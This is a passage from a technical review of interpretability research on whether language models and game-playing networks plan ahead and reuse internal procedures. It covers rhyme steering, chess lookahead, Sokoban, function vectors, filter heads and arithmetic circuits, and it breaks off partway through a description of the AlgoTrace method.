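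This pattern fits their explanation, but it could also come from repetition. The models always chose the most likely token, which can lead to loops, and the next numbers in a loop are easy to predict without any plan. The regressions also had thousands of inputs but only 69 examples for each position. The team used a method that discourages large coefficients, but they report how well the regressions fitted these sequences and describe no test on new ones.

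Their other experiment measured only outputs. The models saw 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and had to continue the series. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9, but it averaged 9.4 when the 64 numbers in the prompt were Llama's own earlier output. Llama's first number changed significantly for five of the seven means tested, but in two of those five cases it moved further from the true mean. For Qwen, none of the seven differences was significant. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for free text.

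### Why readable information may go unused

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) accept a representation as a plan only if it causes the model to write the planned word and also shapes the words that lead up to it. Predictable output is not enough. In their example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and a probe could probably predict many later numbers even though the model only has to add two each time.

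The room puzzle has the same problem. Just before a model writes "45", a probe might read "91" from its activations, and 91 does follow 45 in the path. But 91 is also the goal given in the prompt, so the activations could encode it even if the model hasn't worked out any of the path.

A powerful probe may also compute part of the prediction itself. This is one reason *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), which trained two-layer networks to predict later activations, calls its results inconclusive. Information about later text can also be present because it helps predict the current token. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about stories, where signs of a coming event may reflect anticipation or may simply help with the present sentence. In a tense scene, for example, the tension affects the next word and also makes a later fight more likely.

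The clearest case of information that probes can read but the model doesn't use comes from rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as one ending in "fright", and trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models they tested, the probes did much better at the line break than at the tokens just after it. But in ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

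When Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet that rhymed differently, only the largest Gemma model often switched to the new rhyme. The Qwen and Llama models kept the old one, because they were still taking it from the last word of the first line. Attention had probably copied the rhyme to the line break, where a probe could read it but the rest of the model hardly used it.

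## Changing a model's internal plan and watching the output

The first causal evidence of latent planning in a language model also came from rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found "rabbit" in the activations before the second line began, although they had expected the model to improvise most of the line and choose a rhyme only at the last word. When they suppressed "rabbit" at that point, earlier words in the line changed as well as the last one.

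### Finding the rabbit

The researchers used a transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates a model's feed-forward blocks in a form that people can read. A simple version takes a block's input h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

where f is a fixed function and training sets the W and b terms. Training also keeps most entries of z at zero. These entries are called features, and ideally each responds to a single concept, such as rabbits. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.

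A feature circuit is a graph of the features active on one prompt. Its connections show how much each feature raises or lowers the others and the scores of possible next tokens. The calculation treats attention patterns as fixed, so the circuit can't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. The circuit also describes an imitation of the model, so researchers have to check it by changing the features in the model itself.

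In Haiku's circuit, the sound of "grab it" activated rhyme features, which in turn activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. The "rabbit" features also promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison. When they injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with the first line "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the carrot couplet, such changes had an effect only when made at the line break.

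In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended the line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. This figure measures how strongly an injected word controls the line, and Haiku may plan less often without the injection. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may have written the others without planning, or the transcoder may have missed the features.

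### The accountant and the article

Hanna and Ameisen based their two conditions for a plan on this experiment. The first is forward planning, in which the plan causes the model to write the planned word, with at least one token between the plan and the word. The second is backward planning, in which the plan shapes the words before the planned word so that it fits.

For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" after "is". This meets only the first condition, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

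Their main test needs a plan only one word long. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", but only because "accountant" comes next. The circuit of Qwen-3 14B, an open model with 14 billion weights, looks roughly like this:

```
"financial records" → accountant → say "an" → "an"
```

The prompt activates features for accounting and for tokens that begin with "acc". Those features activate others that promote "an", and the model writes "an" before any part of "accountant".

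Hanna and Ameisen ran the test on five sizes of Qwen-3. All of them nearly always wrote "a" where it was correct, so only the rarer "an" distinguished them:

| Qwen-3 size | Cases that need "an" | Planning features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Always wrote "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Partly correct, improving with size | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14B | Over 80% correct | Many active in both |

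Being unable to work out the planned word does not fully explain why the smaller models failed. In a related task, a prompt says there were five dogs and four went away. Models with fewer than 14B parameters could calculate that one dog remained but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

To test whether the planning features matter, Hanna and Ameisen set them to zero in cases the model had got right. Accuracy fell where the answer was "an" and hardly changed where it was "a", which makes sense if "a" is the default that a model can write without knowing the profession. They also multiplied the features by five in cases the model had got wrong. This greatly improved performance on "an", even in the 4B and 8B models, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The boosting experiment is clearer evidence than the zeroing experiment, because setting random features to zero occasionally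 hurt performance too.

Most of the planning features' effect must pass through intermediate features, such as the one for saying "an". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding all other features fixed, the benefit largely disappeared, and boosting did harm as often as it helped. This is evidence against the explanation that no planning is involved and the vector for "accountant" directly raises the score of "an" because the two vectors are similar. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single expression, but that is less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where models also planned the verb.

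### Couplets in Qwen-3

Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, and Qwen-3 did much less of this than Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and had them complete the couplets. The circuits of the larger models suggest that they begin the second line with little planning. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line break make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. After "Fury burns where calm once stayed", this sound led the 14B model to end its line with "laid".

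Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and injected those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. This meets the first condition. The steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but apparently not in a way that prepared for it. When they removed the last word and kept steering, the model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme whether it was completing the line written under steering or the original line.

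They did find some shorter plans. A feature for "night" was sometimes active just before the 14B model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features in children's stories produced fitting phrases such as "had a recurring dream". But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets.

### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, conclude instead that implicit planning is universal and present in models with only a billion weights. They wanted a method that others could repeat, since Haiku is a closed model and transcoders are expensive to train. For each of ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight", they averaged the activations at the end of 85 first lines, then used these averages to compute steering vectors between families. They added each vector at a single token, with a strength of 1.5, in 23 open Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

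With the vector added, the model usually produced the new rhyme about as often as it rhymed without steering. After a line ending in "wing", Gemma-2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the second line had prepared for its rhyme, the model should still choose a word with that rhyme more often than chance. All the models did, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme almost as often as unsteered lines led to theirs. Steering towards a noun also changed the article before it. In questions where the answer could be "an eye" or "a heart", for example, models wrote "an" less often when steered towards "heart".

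This is a better test of whether the words of the line fit the rhyme, because nothing else can supply the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model chose the last word, which could have hidden a small advantage of the steered line. But Maar and colleagues' test may also be affected by something other than planning for a sound. Words in a rhyme family can share a theme, as "light", "night" and "bright" do. A vector averaged from lines with these endings could make the model write about light. If it then wrote "bathed in a golden", that phrase would lead to "light" even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

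Every model responded to steering at the last word of the first line, typically in early layers. Changing that word's vector in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word itself, so a new rhyme may only show that the model uses the word in the prompt when it produces the rhyme. Steering at the line break is better evidence of a stored plan, but it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B.

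### Five attention heads

Gemma-3 27B was the only model in which Ma and Rui could often change the rhyme by patching the line break. They also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break. Up to about layer 30, patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme. After that, this effect drops sharply and patching the line break begins to work. Replacing the whole vector at the line break in layer 33 produced the new rhyme in 63% of attempts.

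They then patched only the attention heads that attended most strongly from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top one, two or three heads had almost no effect. Patching the top five, in layers 28 and 30, produced the new rhyme in 46% of attempts, which is 73% of the effect of replacing everything. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

In a stricter test that isolated the route through these heads, Ma and Rui changed only the rhyme word's vector, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. This recovered 90% of the full effect. The five heads therefore seem to carry nearly all the rhyme information that Gemma uses at the line break, although the percentages are imprecise because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

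The result also shows that size alone doesn't determine where a model stores its rhyme. In Llama-3.1 70B, replacing the line break's activations in every layer at once produced the new rhyme in 2% of attempts, compared with 75% for the last word's activations. Ma and Rui measured only the rhyme, not whether the words before it changed to suit it, so they tested what Hanna and Ameisen call forward planning.

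### Planning a word or a sound

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2 2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". To count as evidence of planning, a feature had to promote a specific later word. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next token, remove the later word and change at least one token between them. No feature met both conditions. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so they classified the couplet as improvised.

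The four couplet studies therefore asked different questions:

| Study | Models | Question about couplets | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Does a steered line suit the new rhyme better than the original line? | No clear sign of it |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Does the line lead to its rhyme once the first line is gone? | Yes, above chance in all |
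| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Does patching the line break change the rhyme? | Only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2 2B | Does a feature for a specific later word shape the line? | No, in one couplet |

A model could have the sound "-ight" as its target without having selected "night" or "light". Maar and colleagues would count this as planning if the target affected the line, but Nainani and colleagues would probably miss it. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from definitions and thresholds. It is still unclear whether small models adapt a line to a coming rhyme, and not just to a related theme.

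Nainani and colleagues found more planning in code. They analysed 60 short Python problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 2B solves, and classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. They left out the rest as unclear, for instance because the supposed goal was already in the prompt or because steering produced nonsense. In one planned case, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which Python numbers 1:

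```
sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])
```

Before the model wrote the comma, a feature already promoted "1". Suppressing that feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the program no longer sorted by the second element. This fits the idea that the model had planned the "1", but anything that stopped it from writing the comma would also have removed the "1", which can't appear once the bracket is closed. The evidence for a plan therefore depends on the feature's label, and Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features passed their test even though most of the tokens they promote were unrelated to the task.

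The base model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one failure, it had features for both "2" and a minus sign. The "2" belongs in the correct formula, while the minus sign leads to a wrong one. Suppressing the minus-sign feature made the model write the correct formula. Instruction tuning may therefore help a model choose between plans it could already form.

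### Looking ahead in chess

Games are a harder test of planning, because a goal alone doesn't determine the next move. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the neural network in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines the network with a search program, but the team used the network alone. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and chooses a move in one forward pass.

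In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only if White foresees the rook move. They selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In each, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's, so that simple heuristics would mostly ignore it. They then patched activations from the changed board into a run on the original, one square at a time.

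Patching the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential square reduced the log-odds by an average of only 0.55. The team also found an attention head in layer 12 that often passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking this connection had a much larger effect than blocking the head's other 4,095 connections.

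This is stronger evidence of lookahead than the couplets, because the network has to compute the rook's move to h4, while a rhyme sound is available from the prompt. But Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several.

Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 positions where Leela was roughly undecided between two good lines. Disrupting the square of the later move in one line often made Leela more likely to begin the other. So the choice of first move depended on what would follow in both lines, as expected if the network compares them. Cruz cautions that sophisticated pattern matching could produce the same results.

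Even a working lookahead doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to read the move each one ranked highest. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer gave the right answer but the final output was wrong. Jenner and colleagues' tests still detected lookahead in these positions. Later layers gave increasing weight to safe moves, and steering against this tendency recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

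Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safety overrides the result of the lookahead. Their steering experiment supports this, but 87% of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, so steering the model towards aggressive play might have recovered many of them even if something else had caused the error. Either way, a researcher who had found the lookahead and shown that it affects the output would still have predicted the wrong move in these positions.

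### Forming and revising plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network is recurrent, running the same layers three times for each move, and it learned by trial and error without a built-in model of the game. The paper's definition of planning is stricter than Hanna and Ameisen's, because it requires a planner to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them.

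Probes could predict from each square's activations whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. Making the network wait five moves before acting improved them. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. The evidence that the network evaluates plans comes mainly from such examples, and is less systematic than the evidence that it forms them.

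Bush and colleagues tested whether the routes guide behaviour. They added the probes' vectors to the activations to erase a short route and suggest the start of a longer one. For the player's route, the network took the longer way and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% for random vectors of similar size. For a box's route, the rates were 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

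Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found part of the mechanism in the weights of a Sokoban network. Some weights encode how each push changes a box's position, and they extend a route one square at a time from either end. When a route reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, which lets another route replace it. This is a form of backtracking, and it is much closer to a search algorithm than anything researchers have found by intervening on language models.

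### A goal is not yet a search

In the room puzzle, a model that represents the goal still has to work out which exit leads there. Couplets rarely pose this problem, because many different lines can end in "rabbit". A poorly chosen early word seldom makes the ending impossible, and the model can adjust as it writes. The accountant test is simpler still, because the model only has to choose the right article, "a" or "an".

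Language models can represent more than one candidate at once. Haiku had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit", and suppressing one led it to write the other. But the prompt could activate both words by association, much as a model gives many possible next tokens some probability. To show that a model searches, researchers would have to find that it works out what would follow from each candidate and that the result affects its choice. None of the couplet and code studies tested this. An experiment like Cruz's could use two possible endings, one of which creates a difficulty halfway through the line, and check whether changing the model's representation of that difficulty changes the ending it picks.

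The game networks show that training can produce such comparisons, but they had advantages that language models lack. Leela learned to match the choices of a search program, and the Sokoban networks can repeat their computation before they act. GPT-5.4's results on star graphs suggest that some language models do more in their internal computation than hold a goal, but nobody has published an intervention that shows how GPT-5.4 finds its answers.

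## Evidence for and against procedures reused across tasks

The best-known operation that language models reuse is continuing a repeated pattern, which is done by attention heads called induction heads. If a text contains "114 45" and later "114" again, the head finds the token that followed the earlier 114 and makes 45 more likely. An earlier layer first has to copy each token's identity into the next token's vector, as in Ma and Sojoudi's construction. Induction heads work on arbitrary tokens, so they can help with many tasks, but continuing a repetition is a very small operation and doesn't involve planning. Researchers have since looked for larger reused operations.

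### Vectors that call up a task

After examples such as "hot: cold, big: small", a language model will complete "fast:" with "slow", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that pass this information to the last token. For GPT-J, their method was:

1. Run the model on many prompts with examples of one task, and average each head's output at the last token.
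2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer fit the task. Run the model again with one head's output replaced by its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
3. Repeat this for every head and many tasks, and select the ten heads with the largest average effect.
4. Add up the selected heads' average outputs for a task. The sum is the function vector for that task.
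5. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt that has no examples.

Steps 2 and 4 compute:

effect of a head = P(correct answer, with the head's average inserted) − P(correct answer)

function vector = sum of the selected heads' average outputs on the task

On six tasks, including opposites, capital cities and French translation, GPT-J was right 5.5% of the time without examples, and 57.5% of the time with the vector. For Llama 2 70B, where the team used 100 heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J produced the opposite 67.7% of the time with the vector, compared with 0.3% without it.

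The model reuses the same ten heads across all these tasks, but the heads only pass on which task to do. Adding the vector in late layers has much less effect, which suggests that the layers after it still have to carry out the task. A function vector is therefore more like the name of a procedure than the procedure itself, and the model can use these heads for two tasks while computing the answers in different ways.

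Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors combine. For the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", they built a vector for "capital of the last country" by taking "copy the last item", adding "capital of the first country" and subtracting "copy the first item". They did the same for other tasks on the last item of a list, with mixed results in GPT-J:

| Task on the last item | Ten examples, no vector | Vector extracted from examples | Combined vector |
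|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
| Capitalise | 91% | 64% | 76% |
| Put in the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The combined vector for capitals did better than a prompt with ten examples, while the one for French hardly worked. Choosing a word and transforming it may be separate operations in some tasks but not in others. Lippl and colleagues later extended the method to single reasoning steps, producing primitive vectors.

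### Two tasks, one circuit

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether different tasks use the same components in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They traced two tasks through GPT-2 Medium. In the first, the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, such as "Mary" after "John gave a drink to". In the second, it reads a list of three coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and has to give the colour of one of them. They patched attention heads one at a time to find those that directly affect the answer, then the heads that affect those, and so on back through the model.

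Of the 32 heads in the colour circuit, 25 were also in the name circuit, including heads that detect a repeated word and heads that copy the answer. In the name task, the inhibition heads suppress attention to the repeated name. They were also active in the colour task, but there they attended to all the colours, and the model was right only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues then forced three inhibition heads, and one head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to, to attend to the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, or to 81.5% when they changed only the inhibition heads. The rise alone is weak evidence, because the intervention in effect supplied the information about which colours to avoid. The behaviour of the copying heads is stronger evidence, because they paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts, even though the experimenters had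 not changed them directly.

The team had chosen two tasks they expected to need similar steps. Other researchers found a circuit in GPT-2 Small for a "greater than" task that shares essentially no heads with the name circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) argues against presuming either reuse or its absence in a new setting, which seems right given how few pairs of tasks anyone has compared.

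### Rules about roles

An operation is more general if it works on the role a word plays and not on the word itself. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3 70B puzzles such as "cup lamp cup, tree pen tree, door fish", where the answer is "door". The rule here is ABA. Other puzzles followed ABB, so that "door fish" would continue with "fish". The words were random, so associations between them were no help, but the model was right 95% of the time after two examples. The team identified three kinds of attention head:

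- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, detect which earlier word the third word of an example matches, and represent it as an A or a B.
- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, continue the pattern of roles and predict that an A comes next.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word that plays this role in the unfinished example, here "door".

To separate a word's role from the word itself, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word ended an example but was an A in one prompt and a B in the other. Patching heads of the first two kinds moved the answer towards the word in the other role. When they switched off heads of any of the three kinds, starting with the most important, the probability of the correct answer soon fell to zero. When they switched off the least important heads in the same layers instead, it took almost every head to do as much damage.

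A head's score as a symbolic induction head correlated strongly with its score as a function-vector head (r = 0.82), but barely with its score as an ordinary induction head (r = 0.13). This suggests that some function-vector heads compute which role comes next. The abstraction is imperfect, since the outputs of the first two kinds of head still carry some information about the particular words.

Other models solve the same kind of puzzle differently. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained transformers the size of GPT-2 Small on it from scratch. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but no symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, their layers gradually rotated the vector at the last token until the output stage could read the word in the right role.

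Li and Webb tested for abstraction by swapping the average A vector for the average B vector at the third word and counting how often the answer flipped. The answer almost never flipped after training on 200 different examples, and always flipped after training on 100,000. With a vocabulary of only 100 tokens and two rules, the model solved new puzzles, but the answer flipped just 5% of the time, compared with 95% when there were ten rules. Networks without attention also passed the test when the data were varied enough. As with the path-finding models of Saparov and colleagues, the variety of the training data determined whether the model learned a shortcut or a general method. Language models train on far more varied data, so it is plausible that they learn general operations, but these results don't show which ones.

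### Filtering lists and searching images

Filtering, or picking the items that meet a condition, is a standard building block in programming. It would be useful in the room puzzle for selecting the connections that lead to the goal. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found attention heads in Llama-70B that filter ordinary lists. Where a head attends is determined by comparing a query vector from the current token with earlier tokens. In these filter heads, the query encodes a condition such as "is a fruit".

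The team took these queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into a prompt that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then chose the fruit in the new list 86% of the time. The transfer also worked between languages and list formats. Using the same heads, the transfer succeeded 84% of the time for people's professions, 50% for nationalities and 4% for rhymes. Function-vector heads had almost no effect in this test, so the two mechanisms are distinct.

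When Sen Sharma and colleagues blocked the 79 filter heads, less than 2% of the model's heads, accuracy at picking an item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Blocking the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%. But the model still counted matching items correctly 90% of the time with the filter heads for that task blocked, and blocking hardly affected its ability to determine whether a match existed.

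Moving the question in front of the list also brought the transfer rate close to zero. The model can then check each item as it reads it and store a mark on those that match. When the team added such a mark to an unrelated item, the model chose that item. The model thus has two procedures for the same question, and the order of the text determines which one it mainly uses. An entry for "filter" in a library of primitives would have to include the conditions under which the model uses it.

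Some vision-language models, which take images as well as text, go through a scene one object at a time. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, studied Molmo-7B, which counts objects by writing the coordinates of each in turn. Its training rewarded correct coordinates and did not specify where to attend, yet its attention moved from object to object with the text. Attention followed the text most closely in layer 19. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the other object's coordinates, and this effect was also largest in layer 19. The team traced it to a few "search heads" in that layer. They found similar heads in Qwen2.5-VL, where switching off even a small number substantially reduced accuracy, while switching off random heads did not.

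When a swap moved the model's attention ahead to a later object, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When a swap moved its attention back to an object already counted, the model did not restart from that point, so it keeps some record of its progress. This is search in the sense of looking for things in a picture, and it does not involve comparing the consequences of different moves. The written coordinates also guide the search, so it is only partly internal.

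### Arithmetic as a bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found no general algorithm for addition in Llama-3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B or GPT-J, even though such an algorithm is well known and language models have seen many examples of addition. In Llama-3 8B, they first isolated a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on short sums. In this circuit, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last token, and feed-forward blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer.

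Within those blocks, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many of them followed simple rules. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron responds when the result is between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even. Each rule also fits many wrong answers, but more rules support 158 than any other answer. The team matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind.

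Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the arithmetic problems it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were not important for any of the other three. This is evidence against a single arithmetic procedure, though the operations could still share parts in the attention heads and the other neurons.

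Nikankin and colleagues point out two limits. People defined the types of rule, so the method could miss patterns that people don't recognise. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they don't receive the separate digits that the school method needs.

### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a newer Llama 8B, and concluded that all three do use an algorithm. They found that the models represent a number a by its size and by its position on several circles:

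a, together with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

These values form a helix when plotted with a single circle. The circle with T = 10 represents the last digit, like a clock face with ten hours. On it, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 8 is eight tenths. Adding the angles gives one and a half turns, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward blocks in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer.

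To test whether the model uses this structure, they replaced the vector for a number with a reconstruction made from the nine values above. Patching the real vector into a prompt with a different first number raised the original answer's score by 8.34 at the best layer. The reconstruction raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. The helix also worked for subtracting 23, but it did worse than a general-purpose compression of the same size for integer division, multiplying by 1.5 and a simple equation. Models may therefore reuse a representation of numbers across some tasks but not others.

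### How the accounts can coexist

The two studies partly describe the same computation at different levels. The helix is how the model stores numbers, and the heuristics are what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that responds to even numbers can use the circle with T = 2, and one that responds to a range of results can use the number's size. Together, many such neurons could turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. It is still unclear whether the neurons jointly add angles or each follow a separate rule. Patching in a helix shows that the model uses the helix, but not how its neurons computed it.

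A model can also run approximate and exact calculations in parallel. The study that found the planned "rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One route estimates the size of the sum, and another works out that the sum ends in 5, because the numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate is between 91 and 99, only 95 fits, so the model never has to carry a digit explicitly. The features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" were also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation where the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. A heuristic can therefore be a reusable part too. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a similar split from a 2024 study, in which feed-forward blocks approximate the size of an answer and attention supplies exact remainders.

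Training data and number format also matter. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on multiplication, with a suitable number format, builds an explicit representation of the carry. The paper describes this as compatible with the heuristics in large models, because their training never forced them to learn systematic carrying. Large models do hold some information about carries in longer sums. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that activations for the same output digit separate according to the incoming carry. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study that detected carries with probes did not show that the model used them. It also questions whether the addition circuits found so far are complete, since they leave out the carry.

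Similar models can also learn different algorithms for the same task. In 2025, Belinda Li, Zifan Guo and Jacob Andreas trained language models to track the order of objects through a series of swaps. Some models combined neighbouring swaps, then combined the results, and so on, much as path merging joins ever longer paths. Others first worked out whether the total permutation was even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then used the same kind of merging to choose among the rest. The second method shows that a model can use a heuristic and an algorithm together. Because similar models can differ in this way, researchers would need to check whether a library of primitives compiled from one model also applies to another.

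### What reasoning training adds

In their traces, reasoning models check results, backtrack and try alternatives. Their training could have created these procedures, or it could have taught the models when to use procedures they already had. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues argued for the second explanation in 2025. They added steering vectors for different reasoning steps to base models, which had no reasoning training, and used a reasoning model to determine when to apply them. Without changing any weights, this closed up to 91% of the gap in mathematics scores between the two kinds of model, while steering only about 12% of the tokens. This is good evidence that base models can execute many of the steps. But the timing came from the reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to learn when to use each step.

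*Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a study of instruction tuning, the training that teaches models to follow requests. It compared base and tuned versions of the OLMo-2 models. Both form a compact representation of an instruction before they read the question it applies to, but only the tuned versions use it to select which pathway the later layers follow. Patching the representation at two layers together often had more effect than the separate effects added up. Tests that patch one component at a time, like the ranking of heads for function vectors, can therefore underestimate parts that work only in combination.

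The evidence from vision-language models is more mixed. Before Haputhanthri and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL to point at objects, its attention already moved somewhat from one object to the next, but it counted very poorly this way. Training strengthened this existing movement and aligned it with the written coordinates. Models trained to point in scenes with up to ten objects could then count 11 to 15, whereas models trained to give the number directly fell to 0% accuracy on the larger scenes.

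None of this work directly identifies the algorithm a reasoning model follows, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found no earlier study showing that such a model follows a conventional algorithm. The distinction between learning a new procedure and learning when to use an old one may also be blurry. If a model could already do the single lookup in backward chaining, and learned from training only when to repeat it, it would still have learned a new algorithm.

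## Extracting and combining reasoning steps as vectors

If a language model reuses small steps across many problems, a researcher should be able to extract one from its activations and make the model perform it on demand. Lippl and colleagues attempted this in AlgoTrace (ICML 2026), the most direct test so far of whether language models reason with algorithmic primitives. They studied long reasoning traces, in which a model writes out candidate solutions, measures them and compares them.

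The team studied Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning, a version that Microsoft fine-tuned for reasoning. Besides the room puzzles and the travelling salesperson problem, they used 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions, and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition.

### From text to clusters to vectors

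AlgoTrace has five steps:

1. Run written solutions through Phi-4 and record the residual stream at layer 17 for every token.
2. Sort these vectors into 50 clusters with the k-means method. It places 50 centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats.
3. Label the clusters. For each one, a language model receives 50 random tokens with the 15 tokens before and after them, and describes what they have in common.
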